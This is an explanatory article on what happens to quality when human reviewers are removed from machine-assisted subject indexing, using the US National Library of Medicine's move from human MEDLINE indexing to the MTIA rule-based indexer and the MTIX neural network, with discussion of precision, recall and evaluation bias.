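# Removing Human Reviewers from Machine-Assisted Classification: When Quality Fell and When It Held

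## What human reviewers do in machine-assisted classification

In machine-assisted classification, software sorts documents, images or written answers into categories, and people check some or all of the results. Libraries, news agencies, statistical offices and video platforms use it because material arrives faster than their staff can sort it by hand. At first, several of them had a person check every result, but they later stopped. The effect on quality depends on what the reviewers had been doing, which included more than correcting mistakes.

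### From a document to a search

Much of the evidence comes from subject indexing, which means assigning labels to a document so that people can find it by topic. *Automatic Subject Indexing of Text* (Golub, 2019) describes the steps in the international standard. The indexer works out what the document is about, decides which aspects to label, and translates those aspects into a controlled vocabulary, which is a fixed list of permitted labels with one preferred label for each concept.

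The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) maintains a controlled vocabulary called Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) and uses it to index MEDLINE, its database of biomedical journal articles. *NLM Medical Text Indexer* (Demner-Fushman and Mork, 2016) reported that MeSH had 27,883 main headings. Indexers may use only terms from MeSH. The library's training course, *Indexing for MEDLINE*, gave the example of Van der Woude syndrome, which had no heading at the time, so indexers had to find the nearest existing headings.

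In *The NLM Indexing Initiative*, Aronson, Mork and colleagues follow one article through this process. The article reports how much bupivacaine reduced the flow of calcium into heart muscle cells from hamsters. Bupivacaine is a local anaesthetic that can poison the heart if it gets into the bloodstream. A human indexer gave the article nine labels, including *Bupivacaine*, *Heart* and *Calcium Channels*. Another three were check tags, which are MeSH labels for the kind of subject studied: *Animals*, *Cricetinae* (hamsters) and *Male*.

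Suppose someone types "calcium channels" into PubMed, the library's public search site. The hamster article's title and abstract don't contain that phrase, because the researchers wrote "Ca channels". PubMed compares a searcher's words with the MeSH list and, where they match a heading, looks for the label as well as the words. *PubMed's Automatic Term Mapping Enhanced* (2004), in the NLM Technical Bulletin, illustrates this process with hay fever. In this case, the search finds the hamster article through its label. Without the label, the search would miss the article, and the searcher would have no way of noticing.

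The library's indexing software, the Medical Text Indexer, produced fourteen labels for the same article in 2012. Seven of them were among the nine the indexer had chosen. The software missed *Male*, which a reader could not have learned from the abstract, and wrongly added *Humans*. Aronson and colleagues thought some of the other additions were useful, so a label that differs from the indexer's choice is not always a mistake.

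### Five ways to divide the work

Organisations have split this task between people and software in five main ways. The table lists them from most to least human work, with the stage at which each appeared in MEDLINE.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the labels | What people check | In MEDLINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | A person | Sometimes a colleague's work | Before 2002 |
| Person with machine suggestions | A person, with a list from the software at hand | Each suggestion they consider using | From 2002 |
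| Machine first, with routine review | Software | Every result, before or soon after publication | From 2011, for some journals |
| Machine with selective review | Software | Results chosen by topic, document type, low confidence or complaint | All journals from April 2022 |
| Machine alone | Software | No individual results | Records that no curator picks out |

An indexer working alone did a good deal of reading. In *The Indexing Process*, the National Library of Medicine instructed indexers to find the author's stated purpose, scan the methods and results, and label only subjects that the article discusses, not those it merely mentions. Demner-Fushman and Mork put the average cost of indexing at about $9.40 an article. Human checking also predates the software. In 2001, the library's own staff reviewed the indexing that outside contractors sent in (National Library of Medicine, 2001).

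Indexers still chose the labels after software suggestions arrived in 2002. The software listed about 25 labels to choose from, and its developers preferred to suggest too many rather than too few because the indexer would discard the bad ones. Indexers used it for about 16% of articles in the first year and 62% in 2014, according to figures from the developers that Golub cites.

In 2011 the National Library of Medicine began using software for the first step of indexing in fourteen journals. By 2016 this had grown to 414 journals and almost 10% of the year's indexing. In standard indexing, an indexer labelled each article from its full text, and a senior colleague, the reviser, then corrected the labels and released them. The software replaced the indexer and used only the title and abstract, but a reviser still checked its labels against the full text. The library described the reviser's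 job as adding missed labels, removing wrong ones and supplying the publication type, such as clinical trial.

The National Library of Medicine (NLM) began fully automated indexing with a limited set of journals around 2019. Curators, as the library now called its reviewers, at first scanned every record the software had indexed and later looked only at chosen sets, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (2021). By April 2022 indexing was automated for every MEDLINE journal, but people still reviewed articles on genes and proteins, known ambiguities and clinical trials. They also checked a random 10% of each day's output, which is an audit sample if its purpose is to estimate the error rate. In 2024 the library expected curators to see roughly one third of the articles, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024). MEDLINE as a whole therefore has selective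 review, and curators do not see most new records.

The National Library of Medicine marks a record "Automated" if software alone indexed it and "Curated" if a person reviewed the software's labels, according to the library's documentation. A record with neither value was indexed manually. Outside researchers can therefore compare the three groups.

### What a reviewer supplies

Reviewers correct individual errors in machine-assigned labels, which improves only the records they open. Managers usually have this job in mind when they ask whether they still need a reviewer. In the hamster article, a reviewer would delete *Humans* and, with the full text open, add *Male*.

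Developers also use the corrected labels to train the next version of the software. Every year, NLM's developers used the latest three years of human indexing to retrain the part that assigned common check tags, partly to keep pace with changes in MeSH and in indexing policy. The neural network that took over in 2024 learned from millions of citations published between 2007 and 2022, when people did most of the indexing. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the network still depends on human curation to pick up new headings. Reviewers' labels are not quite as useful for training as indexers' labels. Curators in 2022 judged the software's work against the title and abstract, whereas earlier indexers had read the article, so the older labels contain information that the newer ones lack.

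Review also depends on the reviewer's skill. In 2004 the National Library of Medicine required recruits to have at least a bachelor's degree in a biomedical science, and gave them a classroom course and several weeks of training on the job. Susan Schmidt of the library's Index Section said in *NLM Office Hours* (2022), a public question session, that all the curators were former indexers. They had learned to judge labels by assigning them. An organisation that no longer indexes by hand has no obvious way to train their successors, though this may not become a problem until they retire. Giustini and colleagues also found reports that less experienced indexers relied on the software's suggestions, while some experienced ones ignored them.

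Reviewers also give early notice of systematic faults, so one person's observation can lead to fixes in many records that nobody has reviewed. Aronson and colleagues describe a version of the software that read the letter T as a variant of TX and assigned the label *Texas*. The developers then blocked labels that came from very short abbreviations in that part of the program, which protected every later article. Schmidt described the same sequence in 2022. When a curator found that an acronym had triggered the name of an unrelated drug, the developer traced the cause, searched for other records with the same fault and corrected them.

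The library asks users to report errors, but they almost certainly report very few of them. Schmidt counted 147 such queries against more than 2 million articles indexed since the start of 2021, and took the low number as reassuring. Her figures from curators' checks in 2022, however, put the share of correct labels at about 94%. If 6% of labels were wrong, 2 million articles would have some 120,000 wrong labels, even with only one label each. This estimate is rough because people had indexed some of those articles. Users also cannot easily report a missing label on an article they never found.

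An organisation can end some of these four functions and keep others. When NLM's curators stopped scanning every automated record, correction ended for most of the database. They could still find faults through the random sample, they kept practising on the difficult cases, and the archive of human labels remained available for training. Another organisation could do the reverse, correcting records that users complain about but drawing no sample and producing no new training labels. Its published records might look much the same for a year or two. Losing corrections affects the next document published, but a lack of training labels begins to matter only once the vocabulary or the subject has changed, and skill fades as staff leave.

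### Level drop and error drift

Quality can therefore change in two ways after reviewers are removed. A level drop is an immediate fall in quality, because errors that reviewers used to catch now reach the public. Error drift is a change in the error rate over time as documents, vocabulary or training data change.

Suppose the software gets a share *e* of its labels wrong, and reviewers correct a share *c* of those errors but wrongly change a share *s* of the correct labels. The error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s* with review and *e* without it, so removing the reviewers causes a level drop of *ec* − (1 − *e*)*s*.

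Suppose software is wrong 10% of the time, and reviewers correct 60% of its errors but spoil 1% of its correct labels. Review lowers the error rate to 4.9%, so removing it raises the rate by 5.1 percentage points. If the reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors, because they are hurried or inclined to trust the software, removing them raises the rate by only 0.1 points. A small drop in quality after reviewers are removed can therefore mean either that the software is good or that the review had stopped working some time before it ended.

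Drift is a change in *e* itself. MeSH changes every year, and a model trained on articles up to 2022 has seen no examples of headings created later. NLM's developers had already met this problem with their older software, which borrowed labels from similar past articles. Because no past article carried a new heading, the developers forced new headings onto the suggestion list each year. Drift can also go the other way when developers improve the model. An organisation that tests quality only in the first month after ending review will detect the level drop but not the drift.

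A before-and-after comparison can also mislead by confusing the removal of a reviewer with the replacement of a person who did the whole task. Organisations sometimes do both on the same day. Demner-Fushman and Mork give the example of a study whose title and abstract mention only "rats", while the full text specifies male Sprague-Dawley rats. A human indexer would use the labels *Male*, *Rats* and *Rats, Sprague-Dawley*. Software that reads only the abstract would probably supply only *Rats*. If a journal goes straight from human indexing to unreviewed software, the two missing labels count as a loss of quality caused by nobody reading the full text any more. A reviewer who saw only the abstract would not have restored them. If software already went first and a reviser checked its work against the full text, the same loss would be an effect of removing review.

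### Compared with what?

The right comparison for deciding whether to end review is between the quality after reviewers are removed and what the same organisation could have delivered with them, including the documents that would have waited and those that nobody would ever have indexed. Comparing an unreviewed record with a carefully reviewed one is natural but wrong for this decision.

The library had about 600,000 MEDLINE articles in process in early 2021. In the 2021 fiscal year, articles that people indexed in full took 145 days on average, compared with about one day for automated ones. Until an article's labels arrived, searchers could find it only through the words in its title and abstract, so a search for "calcium channels" would have missed the hamster study for about five months. At the 2016 cost of $9.40 an article, clearing the backlog would have required about $5.6 million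 and enough trained people to do the work. Whether the library could have found the money or the staff is a question about budgets that testing labels cannot settle.

Whether speed matters more than accuracy depends on the user, though. A wrong label stays until someone finds it, while a delay is temporary. A researcher gathering twenty years of trials on a drug loses little if last spring's articles were late, but may never find a relevant trial if its label is missing. For a doctor looking for last month's trials, speed matters more.

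Some collections would have had no labels without machine classification. Golub describes experiments at the German National Library with online publications that the library lacked the resources to catalogue by hand. Librarians who judged the results thought the software found enough of the right labels but added too many wrong ones. Wrong labels add irrelevant results to people's searches, so a poor enough system could be worse than leaving the documents unlabelled.

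An organisation can also have reviewers check only some of the software's classifications. Golub cites a proposal to let software handle only the predictions it is likely to get right and send the harder ones to experts. A fair test would compare removing reviewers with making the best use of as many as the organisation could afford to keep.

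## How the quality of unreviewed classification is measured

An organisation that wants to stop reviewing its software's labels needs to know how good they are without correction. The usual test compares them with labels that people gave the same documents earlier. This is inexpensive and can cover tens of thousands of documents, but it measures agreement with past indexers, which only partly reflects quality.

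### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the software's labels that are correct. Recall is the share of all correct labels that the software assigned. In the usual test, a label counts as correct if the human indexer also chose it.

Chen, Bullard and Giustini (2023), in *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing*, ran a 2011 version of the library's software on twenty articles from 2000, before indexers had software suggestions. One was a nursing article about genetic counselling with an abstract of only 83 words. The human indexer gave it thirteen labels. The software gave it four (*Humans*, *Genetic Counseling*, *Genetic Testing* and *Informed Consent*), and the indexer had chosen all of them. The scores are:

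- Precision: 4/4 = 100%
- Recall: 4/13 = 31%
- F1: 2 × 1.00 × 0.31 / (1.00 + 0.31) = 47%

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It lies closer to the lower of the two, whereas the ordinary average here would be 65%. Software therefore can't get a high F1 by assigning only a few safe labels. For the hamster article, by contrast, recall was higher than precision. The software assigned fourteen labels and the indexer nine, and seven matched, so precision was 50%, recall 78% and F1 61%.

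F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, although searchers get irrelevant articles when precision is low and miss relevant ones when recall is low. The rule-based software that indexed MEDLINE until 2024 had a precision of 74% and a recall of 49%, according to the National Library of Medicine, because its developers preferred to leave out doubtful labels. The neural network that replaced it scored 76% and 72%. Almost all of the improvement was in recall, which the F1 scores alone would not show.

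### Past indexers as the answer key

Two trained indexers often label the same article differently. Funk and Reid measured this in *Indexing Consistency in MEDLINE* (1983), using 760 articles that each had two sets of human labels. They calculated inter-indexer consistency by dividing the number of labels both indexers chose by the number at least one of them chose. If each indexer picks ten labels and they share seven, consistency is 7/13, or 54%.

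Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman (2017), in *12 years on*, set these results beside the software's agreement with indexers in 2014:

| Type of label | Two human indexers, 1983 | Software and indexer, all journals, 2014 | Software and indexer, software-first journals, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check tags | 74.7% | 62.0% | 70.9% |
| Places | 56.6% | 41.5% | 57.2% |
| Other main headings | 48.2% | 35.2% | 48.9% |
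| All of these | 55.4% | 40.9% | 54.0% |

In the software-first journals, the software's choices agreed with people's about as much as people's choices had agreed with each other. This comparison is biased in the software's favor because the library had picked journals where the software did well, and the people who completed those records started from the software's list, which probably led them to keep more of it.

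A consistency of *H* corresponds to an F1 of 2*H*/(1 + *H*). The software's consistency of 40.9% therefore corresponds to an F1 of 58%, which is what Mork and colleagues report for that year. Funk and Reid's indexers would have scored about 71% against each other overall and 86% on check tags. The neural network scored 74% overall and 87% on check tags, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin. The comparison is rough, because MeSH has changed since 1983 and the network's overall figure includes publication types. Still, an F1 of 74% against human labels is about as high as one could expect from another person.

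Higher agreement with indexers doesn't make the network as good as a person. It learned from the work of many indexers, so it tends to choose the label most of them would choose. It could therefore agree with any one indexer more often than a colleague would, while repeating the mistakes indexers share.

Disagreement among indexers also lowers measured quality more in some subjects than in others. In the National Library of Medicine's *Supplemental Q&A from February 28, 2024 NLM Office Hours* (2024), staff said that the network does better on organisms, chemicals, diseases and anatomy than on psychology, sociology, policy and methods. Indexers had been less consistent on the second group, so the network learned from poorer examples and was scored against less reliable labels. Other labels, such as randomised controlled trial, have a fairly clear right answer. *Goals and strategies for the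 indexing of publication types and study designs* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that human indexers missed only about 3% of these trials.

The test also counts a near miss and an absurd label as equal errors. Chen and colleagues found that the software had labeled an article on nursing management *Attention* because its abstract said that a management model had "attracted the attention" of administrators. For another article, it chose *Mutation* where the indexer had chosen *Frameshift Mutation*. The software also gets an error for missing *Frameshift Mutation*, so the near miss adds two errors, while leaving out the concept would add only one.

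Human labels used as an answer key also go out of date. The Technical Bulletin's test articles came from 2017 to 2022, so without newer human labels, the same test cannot detect changes in the errors made on later articles.

### The adjudication of 185 articles

To find out how many of the network's apparent errors were real, library staff ran it on 185 articles from 2022 that people had indexed, then asked indexers to judge each disagreement (Sticco 2024, *MEDLINE Indexing Update*). The indexers had the full text, while the network had used only the title and abstract.

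For each label that only the network had assigned, an indexer could choose one of four ratings: wrong, at least as good as the original indexing, acceptable but less good, or acceptable but unimportant. A similar scale covered the labels that the network had left out. Some of those turned out to be mistakes by the original indexer. The library then recalculated the scores:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
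|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the original indexer | 72% | about 67% | 69% |
| Equal or better labels count as correct | 88% | 69% | 78% |
| Partly correct labels also earn some credit | 92% | about 70% | 80% |

Precision rose by 20 points because the indexers approved of most of the extra labels. Recall barely moved because almost two thirds of the missing labels were for concepts the network had missed. If these results are right, a reviewer who only deleted wrong labels would improve the records very little. Most of the possible gain would come from adding missing labels, which takes longer because the reviewer has to look for concepts the existing labels leave out.

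The library's figures for true errors are slightly inconsistent. It reported that indexers rated 12% of the extra labels as truly wrong, and that these were 5% of all the labels the network assigned. But with precision at 72%, extra labels were 28% of the output, and 12% of 28% is 3.4%. For the share to be 5%, indexers would have had to reject about 18% of the extra labels.

The corrected precision supports the higher figure. A rise from 72% to 88% means that indexers fully approved 57% of the extra labels, but the library reported almost two thirds. If another quarter were partly correct, as the library said, the remaining 18% were wrong. The mismatch may arise because the library averaged some percentages by article and others across all labels, but it has not published the evaluation and had no plans to. The network assigns about thirteen labels to an article, so either figure means about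 one truly wrong label for every two articles.

The library's later estimate of recall, about 77%, is less reliable and probably too high. The library raised the figure from 72% by assuming, in the supplemental answers, that a fifth of the missing labels in its larger test were not real omissions. The same kind of correction had raised recall in the 185 articles by only two points.

The indexers also knew that they were judging a machine's disagreements with a colleague. Some may have been strict because the software was taking over their work, while others may have been lenient because a plausible label is easy to justify and their employer was about to introduce the network. If they were too generous with a quarter of the extra labels they fully approved, the corrected precision would be 84% instead of 88%.

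A larger problem is that the indexers looked only at disagreements, so they could change apparent errors to correct labels but not the reverse. If the network and the original indexer had both assigned a wrong label, it still counted as correct, and a concept that both had overlooked did not count as missing. The true scores could therefore be lower than the corrected ones.

The library could have reduced both problems by mixing in labels on which the two agreed, adding a second person's labels, and hiding where each label came from. These steps would also have shown how a human indexer scores under the same rules. Without that score, readers cannot tell from the 92% figure whether the network is more or less precise than a person.

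Some labels can also have very poor results even when the average is high, and 185 articles are too few to test most labels. *Goals and strategies* collects studies that checked one label at a time, in records labelled by people and by software. Of the articles labelled *Overdiagnosis*, 26.8% were about something else, such as misdiagnosis. The label *Papilledema*, a swelling of the optic nerve, was wrong in 41% of the case reports examined. These checks measure only precision, because they start from articles that already have the label.

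### Measures that do not rely on old labels

Experts can judge whether a record represents an article's main concepts without consulting the original indexing. In *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025) had librarians write down the main concepts from each article's title and abstract before seeing the software's labels, so the labels could not influence what they thought the article was about. The librarians found 53% of 711 automated records adequate.

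This measure is strict because one missing concept can fail a whole record. If an article has three main concepts and the software has an independent 81% chance of covering each, the article has only a 53% chance of passing. The measure is also lenient in one respect, since the librarians did not systematically count irrelevant labels. The study had no human-indexed group for comparison, so it cannot show how many records by human indexers would have passed. Amar-Zifkin and Landry (2026), in *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer*, plan to repeat the study on the neural network and have librarians agree on the concepts before comparing them with the labels.

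Graded usefulness ratings handle near misses better. In the National Library of Medicine's *A MEDLINE Indexing Experiment Using Terms Suggested by MTI* (2002), volunteer indexers assessed whether the software's suggestions would help them in their work. Giustini and colleagues report that by 2004, 37% of indexers called the suggestions fully helpful and 53% called them partially helpful. In *Towards semantic quality control of automatic subject indexing* (2017), Toepfer and Seifert argue that an error's importance can also depend on the concept, and they built a reviewing tool that accounts for this.

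Usefulness depends on who uses the labels, however, because an indexer could discard bad suggestions and a searcher cannot. High ratings given when people still chose the final labels are therefore weak evidence for removing those people.

The effect on actual searches is the measure closest to what users care about. In *Filtering failure*, Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2025) ran a standard search for clinical trials and checked the articles that a filter had removed as animal studies. Among automated records, 4.2% of the removed articles were human studies, compared with 2.2% among manual records. A researcher using the filter would have missed these articles, but the result covers only one kind of search and does not reflect other errors, such as wrong drug labels.

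The 4.2% is a share of the articles that the filter removed, not the share of all human studies that a searcher would lose. A group with fewer genuine animal studies will have a higher percentage even if the software makes mistakes at the same rate.

### Comparisons that can show what reviewers contributed

Any of these measures can describe the quality of unreviewed labels, but to show the effect of removing reviewers, an evaluator has to compare labels with and without review on documents that are otherwise alike.

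One option is to compare parallel groups, which are records from the same period that went through different processes. In MEDLINE, comparing automated with curated records comes closest to isolating the effect of human review, because software chose the first labels in both. The comparison is subject to selection bias because curators chose which records to open, such as those for clinical trials and articles about genes. If those articles are harder to label than average, curated records could look no better than automated ones even if review improved every one of them.

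Manual records can differ from automated ones for other reasons. In the 2025 study by Askin and colleagues, the automated group had 522 non-English articles out of 4,865, while the manual group had none. Records also move between groups. After the search, fourteen automated records became curated, often because someone had added a label for human subjects, but the researchers kept them in their original group. If the sample had been drawn later, those errors would already have been corrected, and the automated group would have looked better than it had been.

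A before-and-after comparison applies the same test to records from two periods. In *Still a filtering failure?*, Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2026) repeated their search on records from the neural network and found that the share of wrongly removed human studies had fallen to 1.1%. No curator had reviewed the automated records in either period, so the fall is mainly evidence about the software. To measure the reviewers' effect, an organisation would have to keep the same software and compare records from just before and just after review ended.

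The selection bias in this design comes from changes in the mix of documents. If an organisation automates its easiest material first, early results will look better than later ones, which include harder material. The National Library of Medicine started with easier material in the software-first journals. In 2014 the software's F1 was 70% in those journals and 58% overall, according to Mork and colleagues.

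Chen and colleagues compared software's labels with people's labels for the same twenty articles, which removes differences between groups of documents. The choice of articles still introduces selection bias. They used core clinical journals and left out articles without an abstract, which are the hardest for software that reads only titles and abstracts. The people had also done the whole classification themselves instead of reviewing the software's labels, so the results cannot show what a reviewer would have corrected.

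A more direct version is to save the software's labels before a reviewer sees them and compare them with the labels after review. An organisation that still has routine review can do this with little extra work, using a random sample so that the reviewers' choices don't affect which records are included. Someone then judges both versions without knowing which is which. The judge has to check the labels the reviewer left alone as well as the ones the reviewer changed, because the drop in quality without review depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch.

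Counting a reviewer's changes would understate the software's errors. Curators at the National Library of Medicine had instructions to leave a label in place unless they were sure it was wrong, according to a message quoted in a 2026 commentary by Askin and colleagues. The curators also generally did not add missing labels outside a narrow set, although missing labels were the network's main weakness in the 185 articles.

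## MEDLINE: quality fell under one indexing algorithm and recovered under the next

Between 2019 and 2022, the National Library of Medicine moved MEDLINE from human indexing to a rule-based algorithm called MTIA (Medical Text Indexer-Auto). Outside librarians then found articles with no label for a main topic and clinical trials labelled as animal research. In April 2024, the library replaced MTIA with a neural network, MTIX (Medical Text Indexer-NeXt Generation). The same librarians tested both algorithms and found that MTIX had half the error rate of human indexers. The recovery came mainly from better software, but how much of the earlier fall came from losing reviewers is less clear.

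### From eight journals to all of them

Askin and colleagues report that the library began with a pilot of eight journals in 2019, reached 40% of journals in 2021 and finished by April 2022. According to the NLM Technical Bulletin, the library aimed to label articles within 24 hours, have experts spend more time on genes and chemicals, and keep improving the algorithm.

Human indexing could not keep up with the literature. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues report that about 734,000 indexed articles were added to MEDLINE in 2013 and 1.28 million in 2023, a rise of 74%. Staff of the National Library of Medicine said in 2024 that the backlog had peaked at more than 850,000 articles. That is about eight months of articles at the 2023 rate.

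Automation eliminated the backlog. Staff put the typical delay at one to three months before automation and one day afterwards. The earlier delay could be longer, and in January 2021 articles waited more than 100 days just to reach an indexer, according to the National Library of Medicine. *Investigating the Impact of the NLM Automatic Indexer on Information Retrieval* (2025), an outside analysis of 4,302 articles, also found that automation shortened the wait, but manual records had more labels on average.

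The human role that automation removed varied by journal. In journals where software already did the first pass of indexing, automation ended the reviser's check against the full text. In most others, it replaced the indexer who had done the whole task.

From 2018, before it fully automated some journals, the library tried a version of the software that also assigned publication types, with people reviewing the results. Curators had stopped scanning every MTIA record by December 2021, so most journals automated after that date never had routine review of MTIA's labels.

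### How MTIA chose its labels

MTIA worked mainly from a dictionary of MeSH headings, synonyms and other trigger phrases. It searched the title and abstract for these, and ranked the matching labels by how often and where the words appeared. It could also add labels that were common on similar articles already in the database. Hundreds of rules then refined the list. For example, the word "patients" triggered the label *Humans*, except in veterinary journals, where patients are usually animals.

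People had written these rules over many years, mostly in response to feedback from indexers. MTIA therefore applied much of what earlier reviewers had noticed, even to records that no reviewer opened.

Each of these steps could go wrong in its own way, as examples from Amar-Zifkin and colleagues show:

- An article on chronic urticaria, a skin condition, shortened the name to CU. MTIA assigned *Copper*, whose chemical symbol is Cu.
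- An article about cauliflower-shaped genital warts received *Brassica*, the plant genus that includes cauliflower.
- A study of undernutrition among older adults in Ethiopia received *Infant, Newborn*. MTIA had probably borrowed the label, since MEDLINE had 275 records on undernutrition in Ethiopian infants and only 26 on older adults.
- A study of patients without cancer received *Neoplasms* as a main topic, because matching the word "cancer" took no account of "without".

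Without tuning, the algorithm could assign two or three times as many labels as a human indexer. A developer at the National Library of Medicine recalled that at one point it added every country an abstract mentioned, even if there were 20 or 30. The developers therefore made it more selective. A stricter cut-off removes the weakest candidates, which are wrong more often than the others, so precision rises. But some of the removed candidates are correct, so recall falls. This is partly why MTIA had a recall of only 49%, with a precision of 74%.

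The decision to favour precision was probably a consequence of removing the human indexers. They had been able to discard the software's bad suggestions, but without them every bad suggestion was published.

The older scores fit this explanation. *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree* (Wilson, 2025) cites figures from Mork and colleagues showing that the software's precision in 2014 was about 60%. Its F1 that year was 58%, which implies a recall of about 56%. MTIA's F1 was also 58%. The test articles differed, but the developers seem to have gained 14 points of precision and given up seven points of recall without improving F1.

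Tuning was only part of the problem, because details such as the ages and sexes of a study's subjects often appear only in the full text, which MTIA could not use. The library's three sets of scores for MTIA differ widely, largely because only some of them count such labels as missing:

| How the library judged MTIA | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Curators checked about 20,000 articles in 2022, using the title and abstract | 94% | 86% |
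| Comparison with human indexing of about 500,000 articles, 2021 | About 80% | 52–60% |
| Comparison with human indexing of about 32,000 articles, 2024 | 74% | 49% |

The developer gave the middle row from memory, so it is approximate. The curators' scores are generous because the curators started from MTIA's own list, which may have made them readier to accept its choices, and didn't look for anything the abstract left out. A recall of 86% therefore means that MTIA found most of what a curator would have taken from the abstract, but it is weak evidence that MTIA found most of what an indexer would have taken from the article.

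### Articles with no label for a main concept

Amar-Zifkin and colleagues sampled 998 automated records from 20 working days in February and March 2023. By then, MTIA was indexing every journal. They excluded 287 records that fell outside clinical health or gave too little information. Two librarians assessed each of the remaining 711 records, and two of the researchers settled disagreements.

They judged the labels adequate in 377 records, or 53%. In 307 records (43%), at least one significant concept had no label. In 68 records, a label was broader than necessary. For instance, an article on oxygen therapy had the label *Oxygen* but lacked the available heading *Oxygen Inhalation Therapy*. In 17 records, MTIA had attached a suitable subheading to the wrong label. A subheading narrows a label to one aspect, such as drug therapy. Some records had more than one of these faults.

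One of the incomplete records described a Canadian study of influenza vaccination after heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. The record had labels for Canada, influenza and vaccination but none for cardiovascular disease. A cardiologist searching the labels for heart disease would have missed it. A search for words in the title would have found it, though title searches also return more irrelevant articles.

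The librarians took the main concepts from the title and abstract, so lack of access to the full text can't explain these omissions. A reviewer with only the abstract could have corrected many of them if the job included adding labels. In this respect, the study is better evidence of the possible value of review than MTIA's low recall against full-text indexing.

The librarians found no missing concept in 57% of articles, which can be consistent with the 86% recall that curators had reported a few months earlier, because one missing concept was enough to fail a record. If each article had four main concepts and MTIA had an independent 86% chance of covering each one, it would cover all four in 0.86⁴, or 55%, of articles.

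The size of the fall in quality is unknown because the study had no human-indexed records for comparison. Human indexers also leave out concepts that a librarian might want. The librarians were not trained indexers, and some of the labels they expected may have been for concepts that the articles didn't discuss in enough depth to qualify under the library's rules. Nobody has measured how often human indexing would have failed the same test, but if it had failed on a quarter of records, MTIA's omissions would represent a fall of 18 points rather than 43.

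### Clinical trials removed as animal research

The 2025 study by Askin and colleagues did have comparison groups, and it tested an actual search. Systematic reviewers, who try to find every study on a question, often use a filter that removes records with an animal label but no *Humans* label. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, includes this filter in its standard search for randomised trials.

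The researchers ran the Cochrane search in March 2023 for articles published in 2021 and 2022. They kept only the records that the filter had removed, and two people screened each one to find the human studies among them:

| | Automated | Curated | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records removed by the filter | 4,865 | 3,062 | 2,517 |
| Human studies among them | 205 (4.2%) | 69 (2.3%) | 56 (2.2%) |
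| Clinical randomised trials in humans | 67 (1.38%) | 7 (0.23%) | 5 (0.20%) |

The gap is about twofold for human studies and nearly sevenfold for clinical trials. The two ratios differ partly because the researchers counted laboratory work on human cells as human studies. This work made up more than half of the human studies in the manual group, so people evidently found it hard to classify too. Clinical trials are the fairer test because the Cochrane search is meant to find them. But the sevenfold figure depends on only five trials in the manual group, and the counts are consistent with a ratio anywhere from about three to seventeen.

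These are shares of removed records, not of all records. The paper's warning that the filter could remove one human study for every 100 automated records in a set of search results is wrong on this point. A share of 1.38% means between one and two trials for every 100 removed records. If the filter removes a tenth of the results, the loss is between one and two trials for every 1,000 results. The share of all human trials that the filter removed is unknown, because the researchers didn't count the trials it correctly kept.

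People also made some of these mistakes. The most common cause in every group was an article that reported both human and animal work. Such articles accounted for 87 of the 205 errors in automated records (1.8% of the removed records) and 28 of the 56 in manual ones (1.1%).

Misread abstracts account for much more of the gap, and almost anyone reading those abstracts would catch the errors. In 32 automated records, MTIA applied animal labels to a human study because the abstract mentioned earlier animal research as background. The same error occurred in four curated records and no manual ones. Mentions of meat, milk and other animal products led to errors in 39 automated records, compared with four curated and two manual. Three automated reviews received animal labels although their abstracts said that they had excluded animal studies.

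Language doesn't explain the difference either. Only 15 of the 522 non-English articles in the automated group were human studies, so leaving out all 522 raises the automated error rate slightly, to 4.4%.

If the curated records started out with the same error rates as the automated ones, the curators corrected about half of the mislabelled human studies and more than four fifths of the mislabelled clinical trials.

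However, curators did not choose records at random, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Records that MTIA had recognised as trials may well have had abstracts that were clear in other ways too, which would make review look too effective. Articles on genes and proteins often combine human cells with mice, so their records may have had more errors than average before review, and the comparison would then understate its effect.

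This test also shows that the shorter wait for labels could help some searches and harm others. An article that is still waiting for an indexer has no animal label, so the Cochrane filter leaves it in the results. Someone using the filter was therefore less likely to miss a trial with no labels than one with the wrong labels. But a researcher searching for a disease by its MeSH heading would miss any unlabelled article.

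### The neural network that replaced MTIA

MTIX took over in April 2024. It estimates how probable each label is for an article, rather than looking up words in a dictionary. It uses the title, abstract, journal name, publication year and indexing year, up to a limit of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). According to the NLM Technical Bulletin, it can assign *Hip Fractures* to an abstract that mentions "complex fractures and dislocations of the hip" because it uses word order and context.

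Staff trained MTIX only on articles that people had indexed, excluding any that MTIA had labelled. The indexers had read the full text, so the training data linked each abstract to labels based on evidence elsewhere in the article. MTIX can often predict such labels for new articles. For example, *Male* is a safe guess for an article about prostate surgery even if the abstract doesn't mention men. MTIX still has no access to the full text, partly because publishers' licences don't allow it and partly because many articles are too long for the network.

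In the library's test, MTIX had a precision of 76% and a recall of 72%. If a human indexer gave an article 12 labels, software with MTIA's rates would assign about eight, matching six of the indexer's labels and missing the other six. MTIX would assign about eleven, matching between eight and nine and missing between three and four. The number of labels that the indexer had not chosen would rise slightly, from about two to just under three, but when indexers reviewed such extra labels in 185 articles, they judged most of them acceptable.

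F1 for publication types, which searchers use more than most other labels, rose from 67% to 88%. It reached 96% for the check tag *Humans* and 92% for *Animals*. Staff of the National Library of Medicine said MTIX was weaker on newborns, adolescents, young adults and people aged 80 and over, probably because abstracts often don't give enough detail to tell neighbouring age groups apart. MTIX was also weak on subheadings, which indexers had disagreed about most. For headings created after MTIX was trained, the library used word-matching rules like MTIA's instead.

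Askin and colleagues then repeated their test on automated records from May to December 2024. The filter had removed 2,285 of these, of which 25 (1.1%) were human studies. This was half the earlier error rate for human indexers. MTIA's rate would have produced about 96 errors, and the human rate about 51, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. In an earlier conference poster, Askin and colleagues reported that none of the 25 was a clinical study. The most common cause of error was again an article that combined human and animal research.

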